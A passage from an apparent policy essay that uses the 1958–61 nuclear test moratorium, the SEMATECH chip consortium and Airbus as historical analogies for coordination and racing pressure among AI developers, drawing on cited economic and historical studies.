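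The order also didn't stop American laboratories from designing weapons. Livermore sought a treaty that would still allow tests underground or in deep space. It also promoted Plowshare, a program to use nuclear explosions for peaceful jobs such as digging canals, which could help preserve the skills needed for weapons tests. Ogle (1985), in *An Account of the Return to Nuclear Weapons Testing*, says Los Alamos was less interested in halfway measures and wanted either to test properly or to have a treaty. Meanwhile, the test organization broke up. The Army went from 1,000 people at the Pacific proving ground at the end of 1958 to 20 a year later.

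### The flaw that the pause uncovered

With no tests to prepare, designers at Los Alamos went back over puzzling results from their last tests. A modern fission bomb has high explosive around its plutonium or uranium, and a crash or fire might set off that explosive at a single point. The bomb should then produce no significant nuclear explosion, a requirement designers call one-point safety.

In June 1959 two Los Alamos scientists reported that the result might depend heavily on where the explosive went off. Several weapons that had seemed safe in tests might therefore be unsafe. According to *Hydronuclear Experiments* (Thorn and Westervelt 1987), this cast doubt on the safety of four weapon systems that had entered service in 1958. The military severely restricted how its crews handled the weapons, and production of some of them stopped.

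Los Alamos proposed tiny underground experiments. Each series would begin with too little nuclear material for a chain reaction, and experimenters would add a little at a time. Bradbury wanted to be sure that President Eisenhower understood what the laboratory was doing, and Eisenhower approved the plan. Los Alamos carried out 35 experiments, starting in January 1960. The largest released as much energy as 0.4 pounds of high explosive, and most released far less.

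The experiments led to a safer version of one bomb already in service. When an American B-52 carrying four of the safer bombs crashed at Palomares, Spain, in 1966, the explosive in two of them went off and scattered plutonium, but there was no nuclear explosion. Thorn and Westervelt estimate that a significant nuclear explosion would have been more than a thousand times more likely without the change.

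Thorn and Westervelt, who worked at Los Alamos, use the episode to argue against test bans. The laboratory could fix that bomb quickly only because it happened to have tested the safer version before the moratorium. Another weapon could not be fixed until full tests resumed. This is a good argument that some safety work needs tests, but it leaves out how the problem arose. The government had put the weapons into service while the laboratory was rushing through its last tests before the deadline, and the designers found the flaw once they had time to look. The episode is unusually direct evidence that slowing down can make dangerous work safer.

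### Why the moratorium ended

In his December 1959 *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium*, Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume nuclear testing but promised to give notice first. The Pentagon and the weapons laboratories pressed his successor, John F. Kennedy, to test, and the Soviet military put similar pressure on Nikita Khrushchev. France, which was not part of the moratorium, tested its first bomb in 1960. In a second interview for UNLV, York connected the Soviet return to testing with the French tests.

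Khrushchev resumed testing first, on September 1, 1961, during a crisis over Berlin. The Soviet Union exploded 45 bombs in 65 days, including the largest ever tested. According to the foreword to Ogle's book, the scale of the program is a sign of careful preparation, presumably during the negotiations. Within days Kennedy ordered a return to underground testing, and the first American test followed in mid-September. The two countries tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962, so central control had made testing as easy to restart as to stop.

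In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The ban greatly reduced fallout, but Burr and Montford point out that it also made underground testing routine. President Carter was close to agreeing to a complete ban in 1978 until the directors of Los Alamos and Livermore visited him to argue against it. Harold Agnew of Los Alamos later said that they had "influenced Carter with facts". The United States carried out 1,032 tests before it stopped in 1992.

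### Who watched the factories

The Atomic Energy Commission had to produce weapons and also regulate the safety of the plants that made them. Congress broke it up in the mid-1970s and gave civilian reactors a separate regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The weapons plants went to what became the Energy Department, which continued to oversee its own safety. For more than forty years, the American weapons complex had no independent safety authority, and secrecy kept people living nearby from knowing about releases such as Hanford's Green Run.

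Rocky Flats, a plant near Denver, began making pits, the plutonium cores of nuclear weapons, in the early 1950s. Dow Chemical ran it first, followed by Rockwell International. Plutonium scraps can catch fire in air, and in September 1957 a fire in a production building burned through the exhaust filters and released plutonium. A second large fire in May 1969 caused tens of millions of dollars in damage. Outside scientists then tested the soil and found plutonium beyond the plant's fence, much of it from leaking waste drums.

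Law enforcement eventually intervened where the department had not. On June 6, 1989, agents from the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency raided Rocky Flats, a federally owned plant, to look for evidence of environmental crimes. Rockwell pleaded guilty in 1992 to ten environmental offenses and paid $18.5 million, but prosecutors charged no individuals. The plant stopped making pits in 1989 and never resumed. The cleanup lasted until 2005 and cost about $7 billion.

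Congress had already created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board in 1988. Its experts inspect the department's nuclear sites and make recommendations, which the energy secretary must publicly accept or reject. The board is independent but lacks the full powers of a regulator, because it cannot fine a contractor, halt work or order a plant to close.

Los Alamos itself ordered the two best-known stoppages since then. In July 2004 its director, Peter Nanos, suspended almost all work after two computer disks of classified data seemed to be missing and a laser injured a student's eye. Investigators later concluded that the disks had never existed. Estimates of the shutdown's cost ranged from about $120 million to $370 million.

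In June 2013 another director, Charles McMillan, stopped work in the main plutonium building because protection against accidental chain reactions was weak. The safety board had already pressed the laboratory about this. Two years earlier, technicians had put eight plutonium rods dangerously close together to take a photograph. Some of the operations McMillan stopped did not resume for more than three years.

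No competitor could take Los Alamos's customers while it was closed. This advantage of a monopoly probably made a long stoppage easier to bear than it would be for a private company. But the laboratory was still struggling with the hazard that killed Daghlian and Slotin almost seventy years after their deaths, so the lack of commercial rivals had not been enough to keep its safety culture strong.

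The government also put off much of the cost of its earlier haste. The Energy Department now estimates its environmental liability, mostly for cleaning up after weapons production, at more than $500 billion. Hanford accounts for the largest share. Private firms can also leave pollution for others to pay for, but few could carry a liability that large for decades and stay in business.

### New deadlines and a turn to AI

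The United States is trying to make pits in quantity again. Congress has required the department to be able to produce 80 a year by 2030, at Los Alamos and a new plant at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina. Los Alamos completed the first pit certified for the new stockpile in October 2024, but the department has acknowledged that the South Carolina plant will not be ready by 2030.

Scheber (2025), in a journal of the National Institute for Public Policy, a defense think tank, calls for "greater urgency" at Los Alamos and faster work at Savannah River. He also wants the country to be able to carry out a full nuclear test within two years. The plants have no commercial rivals, but a legal deadline and fear of other nuclear states put pressure on them. The safety board has five seats, and in 2025 it fell below the three members it needs for a quorum.

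The Energy Department's laboratories have also taken on AI work. In November 2025 President Trump ordered the department to begin the Genesis Mission, which combines the department's supercomputers and scientific data with AI models to speed up research. The order compared the mission's urgency to that of the Manhattan Project and described the country as being in a race for global dominance in AI. In December the department announced agreements with 24 organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Nvidia.

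The Genesis Mission pools some computing, data and expertise, but it leaves the companies private and free to compete. It resembles a partial consortium more than the wartime project cited in the order. Its stated purpose is to speed up American research, and any effect on the racing pressure between companies would be incidental.

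## SEMATECH: a consortium that shortened the cycle

SEMATECH was a consortium of American chipmakers that some people now propose as a model for AI. Its members shared work on how to make chips but kept competing to sell them. This makes it much better evidence about pooling research in a competitive market than the nuclear programs, which had no customers to lose. The sharing probably saved the members money, and it helped the whole industry go faster.

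### Catching up with Japan

In the 1980s Japanese companies were overtaking American ones in the chip market. American firms still designed excellent devices, but they were worse at manufacturing them. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, described the gap at a symposium recorded in the National Research Council's *The U.S. Experience* (2003). American factories got 80 to 90% of their wafers, the thin silicon discs on which chips are made, to the end of the production line. Japanese factories got 98% there, and they produced two to three times as many wafers in a given time with the same equipment.

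Japan's government and chipmakers had run joint research projects in the late 1970s, and most observers gave those projects much of the credit. In 1987 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, warned that the American decline threatened national security. That year 14 chipmakers, including IBM, Intel, AT&T and Motorola, formed SEMATECH with a budget of about $200 million a year, about half of it from the Defense Department. The law that authorized the money, now in the United States Code's *Semiconductor Research* (2015), capped the public share at 50%. Its stated purposes were to develop better manufacturing techniques and use them for a variety of chips, and did not include safety.

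American competitors had long been afraid to discuss research with one another because of antitrust law. The National Cooperative Research Act of 1984 gave registered research consortia a partial exemption. Moore said that once the companies could talk, they discovered they were all working on much the same problems, and they could avoid approaches that had already failed for others.

Only American-owned firms could join. Flamm (2009), in *Economic Impacts of International R&D Coordination*, reports that SEMATECH turned away Japan's NEC in 1988, although NEC had a factory in the United States. Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-tech R&D subsidies*, say the rejected firm was Hitachi's American subsidiary. Either way, the founders were bringing domestic rivals together to catch up with foreign ones, so they wanted speed from the start.

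### What the members shared

Members paid annual dues of 1% of their chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. They also lent engineers for 6 to 30 months, who made up about 220 of the 400 technical staff at SEMATECH's site in Austin, Texas. SEMATECH did not design chips, and its bylaws barred it from selling them. Members kept product design and most of their research to themselves, and they could spend as much as they liked outside the consortium.

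SEMATECH first planned to develop manufacturing processes on its own production line. *A Report to Congress*, by the Advisory Council on Federal Participation in SEMATECH, lists the targets as circuits with dimensions of 0.8 microns (millionths of a meter) in 1989, 0.5 in 1991 and 0.35 in 1993. Progress was slow. Moore said some members expected to receive the next generation of technology while others wanted joint research on manufacturing, and that SEMATECH could do little to improve manufacturing without running a factory at full volume.

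Meanwhile, the American companies that made chipmaking equipment were losing ground too. All the members needed good equipment, and they could pay for better machines without revealing their products. SEMATECH therefore increased its spending on projects with equipment makers from less than $30 million in 1989 to about $130 million in 1991, out of a budget of $233 million. Bill George, its chief operating officer, told the Los Angeles Times (1991) that he had carried a notebook with a page headed "Reasons we should have a fab", meaning a chip factory, and he found enough reasons to keep SEMATECH's production line open.

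Some members disliked the change. LSI Logic and Micron withdrew in 1992 and Harris in 1993, complaining that SEMATECH was giving cash to equipment companies instead of developing advanced processes. SEMATECH also made bad investments. *Implementing the CHIPS Act*, a think-tank analysis from CSIS, describes the $75 million it put into GCA, which made machines for printing circuit patterns on wafers and closed despite the money. Still, Congress's auditing office, GAO (1992), judged that SEMATECH was on schedule to show by the end of that year that it could make state-of-the-art chips using only American equipment. SEMATECH and several members expected this to bring American equipment level with Japan's but not ahead of it.

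Commercial secrecy limited what members shared, but they found ways around some of the limits. In "blind benchmarking", for example, they exchanged about 50 measures of performance anonymously, so each company could recognize only its own figures. According to CSIS, one company learned this way that its electricity was the most expensive in the group, and then got its supplier to charge less.

Keeping results from outsiders was harder. At first, an equipment maker that developed a machine with SEMATECH's help had to wait a year before selling it to non-members. Equipment makers lost sales as a result, and both they and the excluded chipmakers objected strongly. SEMATECH dropped the rule in late 1991, though members could still get new machines six to nine months early.

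### When joint research raises effort and when it lowers it

In economic theory, the effect of such sharing on research spending depends on spillovers, the benefits that other firms get from one firm's research. A firm that sets its research budget alone ignores what its rivals will learn from its work. If spillovers are large, each firm is tempted to wait for the others to do the research, and the industry does too little. Firms that set their budgets jointly take spillovers into account, so they do more research.

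If little of a firm's research leaks to its rivals, joint decisions reduce research instead. Each firm's research then mostly helps it take profits from the others, so firms that care about the whole industry's profits will do less of it.

The second case is the one that matters for a race, because in it rivals agree to ease off. But SEMATECH's members never set their private research budgets together. They pooled work on tools and methods that many firms could use, and each company still decided how much to spend on the research that won customers.

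Sharing results also removes duplication. Irwin and Klenow's model shows how large the savings could be. Suppose 14 equal members each pay 1% of their sales and the government matches every dollar. The pool is worth 28% of one member's sales. If each dollar in the pool is as useful to a member as 10 cents of its own research, the pool replaces research worth 2.8% of its sales. The member can cut its total research spending, including dues, by 1.8% of sales and still know just as much, so a consortium can reduce spending without slowing progress.

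Sharing research can also bring more firms into the contest. In *SEMATECH Revisited*, Flamm and Wang imagine two companies that must each complete the same preliminary research before starting a project of their own. For example, suppose the preliminary research costs $90 million, each company's own project costs another $30 million, and each resulting product brings in $100 million. Neither company will start alone, because it would spend $120 million to earn $100 million. If they split the preliminary research, each spends only $75 million, and both go ahead.

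### Did the members spend less?

Irwin and Klenow tested the theory with financial data on 71 American semiconductor firms from 1970 to 1993, including six of SEMATECH's 14 founders. They compared the share of sales that members and non-members spent on research, counting SEMATECH dues as research spending. Before 1988, members averaged 10.5% and non-members 7.4%. Afterward the two groups were almost equal, at 11.4% and 11.3%. They then adjusted for each firm's usual spending, its spending the year before, its age, and year-to-year changes across the industry.

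They estimated that membership lowered research spending by 1.0 to 1.8% of sales. Taking 1.4% as typical, they calculated that members spent about $300 million a year less than they would have without SEMATECH, a 9% reduction in the industry's total research spending. They concluded that the consortium mainly saved firms from duplicating one another's work. In their view, this weakened the case for a subsidy, since firms have every reason to pay for such savings themselves.

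Flamm and Wang objected to both the reasoning and the numbers. They argued that lower spending does not prove the members were only avoiding duplication, because joint decisions can also reduce research when spillovers are small. Savings might also attract new firms, whose research would offset some of the reduction. In the data, 12 of the 71 firms were not directly involved in making semiconductors. Irwin and Klenow had also swapped two sets of results in their main table, and one estimate they printed as a fall of about one percentage point was actually close to zero.

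Flamm and Wang then added 46 firms and extended the data to 1998. Most of their estimates still pointed to somewhat lower spending by members, but the margins of error were very large, and they could not rule out zero effect when they used the method that best dealt with a known bias. In his talk at the symposium, Flamm put the difference between members and non-members at roughly zero. The firmest evidence that SEMATECH was useful to its members is that they kept paying after the federal subsidy ended in 1996, and paid more than before.

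A 1998 study of government-sponsored consortia in Japan by Lee Branstetter and Mariko Sakakibara found a different pattern. Participating firms often spent more on research and got more out of it, partly because they learned more from one another. This fits the theory's prediction for research with large spillovers. We therefore can't assume that a consortium will reduce its members' effort, and whether less effort would slow the race is a separate question.

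Flamm and Wang found that members' research spending fell unusually far behind that of other firms in 1998, because the rest of the industry sharply increased its own. They speculate that years of joint work had let the members "hang back" while other chipmakers spent heavily to catch up. If so, the consortium relieved some of the racing pressure on its members by putting more of it on other firms.

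### From three years to two

Chipmakers improve their products mainly by making circuits smaller. Each new generation of manufacturing technology, called a node, shrinks the smallest features to roughly 70% of their previous size, which fits about twice as many transistors into the same area. New nodes had long arrived about every three years. In 1992 SEMATECH, under its second chief executive, William Spencer, adopted a plan to shorten the interval to two years.

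Its main instrument was a roadmap, a detailed public schedule of what the industry would need and when. Chipmakers depend on many suppliers, and a new node requires new equipment for printing patterns, etching, laying down materials and testing, all at about the same time. One late machine can hold up the rest. The roadmap dealt with this in several steps:

1. A coordinating committee set the feature sizes and other characteristics of each future generation, with a date.
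2. Working groups listed what every part of the manufacturing process would have to achieve by then.
3. The groups identified problems without a known solution, which the industry called "showstoppers".
4. Companies, universities and the government directed research money to those problems.

Spencer and Seidel (2004), in *International Technology Roadmaps*, describe the roadmap effort from inside SEMATECH. In April 1991, nearly 100 people from industry, government and universities met in North Carolina to see whether the country could make a one-gigabit memory chip by 2000, about a generation ahead of forecasts. The industry generally thought it could. Some people doubted that going faster would be worth the money, but the effort continued. About 200 people attended a workshop in 1992 that looked 15 years ahead, and almost 300 attended another in 1994.

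The 1994 meeting was an opportunity to plan for a slower pace. Many experts thought it would be extremely hard for chips to go on becoming four times as complex every three years. But the organizers kept assuming that rate because, according to Spencer and Seidel, "no expectation or algorithm for slowing was agreed upon".

The 1994 roadmap still spaced nodes three years apart, but the industry reached the 0.25-micron generation a year early. The 1997 roadmap then adopted two-year intervals for the generations that followed. The 1994 roadmap had allowed 12 years, from 1995 to 2007, for the four steps from 0.35 to 0.10 microns. At two years a step, they would take eight years.

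Customers benefited as prices fell faster. Flamm reports that the quality-adjusted price of microprocessors fell by 40% a year between 1991 and 1995 and by 62% a year between 1995 and 1999. For the most common kind of computer memory, the annual drop grew from 8% to 53%. Prices also depend on demand and competition, so the faster cycle explains only part of this change.

### How much came from competition outside?

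SEMATECH did not create the desire for speed. Flamm acknowledges that competitive pressure was growing around the world and that introducing new technology sooner was a logical response. There was no similar chip industry without a roadmap to compare against. People have also credited SEMATECH with the recovery of American chipmakers, but Irwin and Klenow point to a weaker dollar, a trade agreement with Japan and a shift in demand from memory chips to microprocessors, which may explain most of the recovery.

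The most likely explanation for the faster cycle is that firms wanted to move faster because they were competing, and the consortium made it possible. A chipmaker could not move early unless its suppliers were ready, and the roadmap removed that obstacle for every firm at once. Each company could also see from the roadmap roughly when its rivals would have the next generation, which may have led companies to try to beat the published date.

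SEMATECH's later history makes it hard to blame only outside firms for the shorter cycle. In 1995 it began working with foreign chipmakers on equipment for larger, 300-millimeter wafers. It reorganized as International SEMATECH in 1999, and its members eventually included Samsung of South Korea and Infineon of Germany. After 1997, industry associations from the United States, Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan sponsored the roadmap. Flamm, who as a US official had helped make the policy of opening SEMATECH to foreign firms, writes that the major producers in no other global high-technology industry all coordinated the pace of new manufacturing technology in such detail.

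New nodes kept arriving every two years after outsiders joined the consortium, which suggests that competition from outsiders was not the main cause of haste. The companies coordinated their suppliers and schedules, but they still sold competing chips.

### Why nobody slowed down

The fast cycle was expensive because each generation needed new research and equipment. Flamm reports that people in the industry repeatedly called for a slower pace to improve profits, but as of 2009 these calls had "gone unanswered". Any firm that waited risked a rival reaching the market first with better chips, so no firm would slow down as long as it thought the others might not. The companies already met regularly, shared a schedule and had worked together for years, yet they were in much the same position as the AI laboratories that did not pause in 2023.

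The comparison calls for caution because the chipmakers wanted to slow down for money, which would have meant higher prices or older technology for their customers. Antitrust law exists largely to prevent such agreements, and SEMATECH's exemption was limited, so an open deal to delay new products would have been legally risky even if the firms had trusted one another. The chipmakers also had no shared disaster to fear, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model, rivals race when that danger is low and hold back when going too fast could ruin them all. The industry's failure to slow down therefore shows that a forum for coordinating speed does not by itself produce restraint, but it does not prove that firms facing a grave common danger would also fail.

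Chipmakers did hold back on one occasion, at their suppliers' expense. Equipment companies had invested in machines for 300-millimeter wafers before chipmakers were willing to adopt the new size. The coordinated plan set a date for the move but did not oblige chipmakers to buy the machines. Moore said that some suppliers criticized SEMATECH for starting the move too early.

### Miscarriages among chip workers

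Chip factories use toxic gases, acids and solvents. In 1988 researchers reported a high rate of miscarriage among women who made chips at Digital Equipment, one of SEMATECH's founders. The study covered only 34 pregnancies among production workers, too few to identify the cause. The industry's trade association then paid $3.8 million for a much larger study. According to UC Davis' *Miscarriages Tied to Making Computer Chips*, the university's researchers designed and ran the larger study independently.

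Schenker, Gold and colleagues (1995) summarize the results in *Association of Spontaneous Abortion and Other Reproductive Effects With Work in the Semiconductor Industry*. They used two methods because each could make up for a weakness in the other. In the first, they interviewed 904 women from 14 companies who had been pregnant between 1986 and 1989, and checked reported miscarriages against medical records. In the second, about 400 women gave daily urine samples, which revealed very early losses that a woman might not notice. The second method didn't rely on memory, but it recorded only 53 pregnancies. IBM commissioned a similar pair of studies of its own workers.

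| Study | Miscarriage rate, fabrication workers | Miscarriage rate, other workers | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Equipment, past pregnancies | 35.3% | 17.8% | 1.98 |
| Industry study, past pregnancies | 14.1% | 10.4% | 1.43 |
| IBM, past pregnancies | 16.7% | 15.1% | 1.40 |
| Industry study, daily samples | 63.2% | 45.5% | 1.25 |
| IBM, daily samples | 57.0% | 44.0% | 1.30 |

(The risks in the industry study are adjusted for age, smoking and other factors, and the IBM figures are adjusted odds ratios.)

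Chance could explain some of these results individually. In the industry study of past pregnancies, for example, the plausible range for the adjusted risk ran from 0.95, a slight reduction, to 2.09. But chance is much less likely to explain all of the results, because studies of different women using different methods agree.

The evidence is stronger for the chemicals. Workers print circuits with photoresist, a light-sensitive coating that then contained solvents called ethylene-based glycol ethers. The risk of miscarriage rose with exposure to the photoresist chemicals, and 10 of the 33 women with the highest exposure miscarried. Fluoride used in etching was also linked to miscarriage in the interviews, though not in the smaller group that gave daily samples. Fabrication workers exposed to neither had no more miscarriages than women elsewhere in the companies. Schenker and colleagues concluded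 that the glycol ethers were probably a cause, even though the measured air concentrations were well below occupational limits.

Women in fabrication rooms who described their work as extremely stressful also had about twice the risk. The question covered tasks and supervision as well as time pressure, so the answers cannot isolate the effect of haste.

These pregnancies came before the two-year cycle, and nearly all of those covered in the interviews began before SEMATECH was doing much, so they cannot show whether the consortium or the faster pace made the work more dangerous. Competing companies did share a hazard that one plant could not easily identify from its own records. Pooling the evidence gave researchers enough pregnancies to compare one chemical with another. A faster cycle could make such research harder, because the industry study took three years and a factory on the new schedule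 might change its process before researchers had found out what the old one did.

By April 1996, most chipmakers had voluntarily stopped using ethylene-based glycol ethers, according to NSF (1996).

### How safety reached the consortium

SEMATECH did some early work on hazards and found a way to replace arsine, a very poisonous gas, with solid arsenic in some uses. The Campaign for Responsible Technology, an initiative by community, labor and environmental groups, wanted much more. In January 1992 the Christian Science Monitor's *Getting Silicon Valley Behind a Green Chip* reported that the campaign was urging Congress to make the environment an explicit goal of SEMATECH, with its own line in the budget. The campaign's coordinator, Rand Wilson, praised the work on arsine but thought SEMATECH had not understood how valuable a nontoxic chip would be.

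Two years later, in fiscal 1994, more than $20 million went to 46 projects with environmental, safety or health goals, according to the Research Triangle Institute's *Workshop on Pollution Prevention Research Needs for the Semiconductor and Electronic Industries* (1995). That was equal to about a tenth of SEMATECH's usual annual budget. Engineers looked for alternatives to silane, a dangerous gas used in chipmaking, and for ways to make hazardous chemicals where factories needed them instead of transporting them. The campaign probably helped bring this about, but the miscarriage studies and the stricter federal air pollution law of 1990 may have helped too.

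The roadmap also gave safety a regular place in planning. Environment, safety and health had one of the 11 working groups in 1992 and one of the eight in 1994. Safer chemicals suited a consortium because they were useful to every member and gave none an obvious advantage in selling chips. But the working group's requests competed for money with everything else on the roadmap, and SEMATECH did not fund all of them. SEMATECH was also a research body, not a regulator, so each company still decided whether to use a safer process in its own factories.

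## Airbus: pooling in order to compete

SEMATECH's members pooled some of their research but kept competing to sell chips. Airbus's members pooled the design, production and sale of large airliners to take customers from American companies. Airbus is now the world's largest maker of airliners, and some people want to copy it with an "Airbus for AI". But the original Airbus gave Boeing a strong rival it might not otherwise have had, and did nothing to calm a race.

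### A partnership of national champions

In the late 1960s France, West Germany and Britain feared that Boeing's new 747 would make American dominance permanent. According to American Compass' *How European bureaucrats built the business that beat Boeing*, no private investors were willing to fund a direct competitor. In July 1967 the three governments launched a project to build a twin-engine jet for 250 to 300 passengers by 1973, at an expected cost of $532 million. According to Works in Progress' *How Airbus took off*, they agreed to pay the entire cost of development. Britain withdrew in April 1969, but France and Germany founded Airbus Industrie in December 1970. Their first aircraft, the A300, entered service in May 1974.

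Airbus Industrie was a partnership under French law that sold aircraft its members built. France's Aérospatiale and Germany's Deutsche Airbus came to own 37.9% each, British Aerospace 20% and Spain's CASA 4.2%. Each country also built part of the aircraft. On the A300, the French made the cockpit and control systems, the Germans much of the fuselage, the British the wings, the Dutch the wings' moving parts and the Spanish the horizontal tail. The members were both Airbus's owners and its suppliers, so each had a reason to keep its real costs from the others.

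Thirty years of pooling produced a large company competing for profit. The French, German and Spanish partners merged in 2000 to form EADS, and in 2001 Airbus itself became a single company. EADS held 80% of it, and the British partner, by then BAE Systems, held the rest until 2006. EADS, which later took the name Airbus, is publicly traded, though the French, German and Spanish governments still own about a quarter of its shares.

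### How launch aid worked

The member governments supported new aircraft mainly through launch aid. A government lent its national company part of the development cost on better terms than a bank would offer, and the company repaid the loan with a royalty on each aircraft it sold. For example, a government that lends $1 billion in return for $2 million per aircraft gets its money back after 500 sales, ignoring interest. If the company sells only 200, the government gets back $400 million and loses the other $600 million.

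This made it possible to fail slowly. Airbus delivered only 4 A300s in 1974 and never more than 16 a year until 1979, when sales finally took off. It made its first operating profit in 1990, and launch aid had passed $22 billion in total by 2018, according to American Compass (2023). The German government also gave its company guarantees against changes in exchange rates, which Klepper, an economist at the Kiel Institute, treats as part of its support. (Airlines pay for aircraft in dollars, while Airbus paid most of its workers in European currencies.)

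The Manhattan Project's contract with DuPont had removed both the risk of loss and the chance of profit. Launch aid removed much of Airbus's risk but left it with every reason to win customers. The aid gave Airbus patient investors, since they were governments, but no reason to compete less hard with Boeing.

### What a second manufacturer was worth

Baldwin and Krugman (1988), in *Industrial Policy and International Competition in Wide-Bodied Jet Aircraft*, estimated what would have happened without Airbus. They simulated the market for medium-range aircraft with two aisles, in which the A300 competed with Boeing's 767, on these assumptions:

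- Each company spends $1.5 billion to develop its aircraft.
- Production gets cheaper with practice. Each time a company doubles the number it has built, the cost of making another falls by about 13%.
- Each company chooses how many aircraft to sell, taking its rival's plans as given, and the total determines the price.
- Airbus accepts a lower return than Boeing because governments are providing the money.

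They adjusted the remaining figures until the model matched the 1984 market, when an aircraft cost about $50 million and Airbus had just under 40% of sales. When they ran it again without Airbus, the model's 1984 price rose to $69 million.

The table gives their results for the whole life of the two aircraft, in billions of 1974 dollars, with future sums discounted at 5% a year. The results are from the more realistic of their two versions, in which airlines can delay a purchase.

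| Region | Customers' gain from Airbus | Cost | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 1.43 | 1.47 (subsidy) | −0.04 |
| United States | 2.30 | 5.28 (Boeing's lost profit) | −2.98 |
| Rest of the world | 1.81 | None | +1.81 |

Europe roughly broke even, and the world as a whole lost about $1.2 billion, partly because two companies had paid to develop similar aircraft. The figure for Europe is sensitive to the assumptions behind it. When Baldwin and Krugman assumed that airlines cared less about price, the subsidy fell to about $0.3 billion and European customers gained nearly $2 billion. The United States lost in every version they tried, and the rest of the world gained.

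Two economists criticized the study in comments published with it. Richard Harris objected that it ignored the help Boeing got from American defense spending, and that it inferred the size of the European subsidy instead of measuring it. Catherine Mann pointed out that airlines could buy other kinds of aircraft or used ones, which would have limited Boeing's prices even without Airbus. McDonnell Douglas, the other American manufacturer, might also have entered the market if Airbus had stayed out. If Mann is right, Airbus lowered prices by less than the model suggests.

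Paul Seabright, who published another simulation of the industry with Damien Neven in 1995, notes in *National and European Champions* that Airbus's later success led many observers, particularly in France, to propose the same model for other industries. But in Baldwin and Krugman's results, customers benefited from getting aircraft earlier and from stronger competition. Anyone who copies Airbus to get those benefits should expect more racing pressure, since Boeing's simulated profit on the 767 fell from $6.3 billion to $1.0 billion once it had a rival.

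### Seventeen years of litigation

The American government saw Airbus as a subsidized attack on one of its best export industries. European governments replied that military and space contracts subsidized Boeing. In 1992 the two sides agreed to limit launch aid to a third of an aircraft's development cost, but the United States withdrew from the agreement in October 2004 and brought a case at the World Trade Organization (WTO). The European Union responded with its own case.

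The WTO eventually found that both sides had given illegal subsidies. In 2019 it allowed the United States to retaliate against $7.5 billion of European imports a year, and in 2020 it allowed the European Union to retaliate against about $4 billion of American ones. Both imposed tariffs, including on goods unrelated to aircraft, such as wine and tractors.

In June 2021 the United States and the European Union agreed to suspend the tariffs for five years. They also promised to work together against unfair practices by others. They had China in mind, where a state-owned company was developing a competitor to Boeing's and Airbus's best-selling aircraft. Under a wider trade agreement in 2025, the United States exempted European aircraft from most of its new tariffs.

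The dispute is a mild example of how a consortium of states can alarm a state outside it. Boeing had been competing with a few European companies that rarely threatened it. After they combined, the US government spent 17 years in a trade dispute with European governments, though the tariffs were small compared with transatlantic trade.

### Wires that were too short

Sharing work among nations helped keep the partnership together, but it also slowed Airbus. The A380, a double-deck airliner for about 555 passengers, was the first big project of the newly formed EADS. French factories built the nose sections, German factories built much of the fuselage, and British and Spanish factories built the wings and tail.

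Airbus's chief executive asked all its engineers to use the same design software, Catia 5, which could put three-dimensional parts into a shared digital model of the aircraft. According to The Seattle Times' *Airbus superjumbo mess not just tangled in wires* (2006), engineers in Germany kept using the older Catia 4 and entered their work into the model in ways that distorted it. When fuselage sections from Hamburg reached the assembly line in Toulouse, some of each A380's about 98,000 wires were too short to connect, and others were too thick to bend as the model showed. Installing the wiring took nearly six months per aircraft instead of two.

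In October 2006 Airbus announced the A380's third delay in a year. The company postponed the first delivery to October 2007, more than 18 months late, bringing the total cost of the delays to more than $6 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Airbus Hit Hard by A380 Setback*.

Different software was one cause of the trouble. In AIN's *Airbus gets to grips with wire woes* (2006), Airbus executive Tom Williams also blamed a poor digital model, late changes for customers and the A380's aluminum wires, which shorten more than copper ones when they bend. National politics made the problems harder to fix. AviationPros' *A380's Wiring Fix for Just One Plane, Not Whole Fleet* reports that Christian Streiff, who ran Airbus for a few months in 2006, partly blamed the software problem on the incomplete merger of the national companies. French and German workers suspected each other of protecting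 jobs.

The A380's production route illustrates the compromise. The Los Angeles Times' *Woes May Have Airbus in a Stall* describes how major fuselage sections went from Hamburg to Toulouse for assembly, and the assembled aircraft flew back to Hamburg for paint and seats before returning to Toulouse for delivery. The president of Emirates, the A380's biggest customer, told Airbus that it could make aircraft 20 to 30% more cheaply if it reorganized.

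Companies can make the same mistake without government involvement. Boeing spread the design of its 787 among suppliers around the world, and it entered service more than three years late. But Boeing could change suppliers more easily than Airbus could close a factory in a member country. ITER, whose members divide the work in a similar way, has had worse trouble.

The A380 was late because Airbus's engineers could not coordinate, and caution had little to do with it. Its managers were in a hurry because customers could go to Boeing. Streiff seriously considered stopping the production line to sort out the wiring, but John Leahy, the head of sales, argued that restarting it might take two years and that many of the 166 firm orders would be gone by then. Airbus kept the line open, and workers partly rebuilt the first aircraft by hand.

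### From the A320neo to the 737 MAX

Four years later, Airbus was putting pressure on Boeing in the single-aisle market, where both companies sell most of their aircraft and Boeing's 737 competes with Airbus's A320. The most detailed account of what happened is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation.

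In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, a version of the A320 with new engines that Airbus said would use up to 15% less fuel. On January 14, 2011, James Albaugh, who ran Boeing's airliner business, told employees that he did not expect Boeing to put new engines on the 737 and that it would probably build a new small aircraft toward the end of the decade.

That spring the head of American Airlines, which had bought only from Boeing for more than ten years, called Boeing's chief executive and warned him that the airline was about to order hundreds of aircraft from Airbus. On July 20 American announced an order for 260, half of them A320neos. It also promised to buy 100 re-engined 737s, which Boeing did not formally launch until August 30, as the 737 MAX. An industry analyst estimated that year that putting new engines on the 737 would cost Boeing about $3 billion, compared with $10 billion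 for a new aircraft.

The 737 is an old design that sits low to the ground, so Boeing had to mount the larger new engines farther forward and higher on the wings, which changed how the aircraft handled. Its engineers compensated with software called MCAS, which automatically pushed the nose down in certain conditions. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time to measure the angle between the aircraft and the oncoming air.

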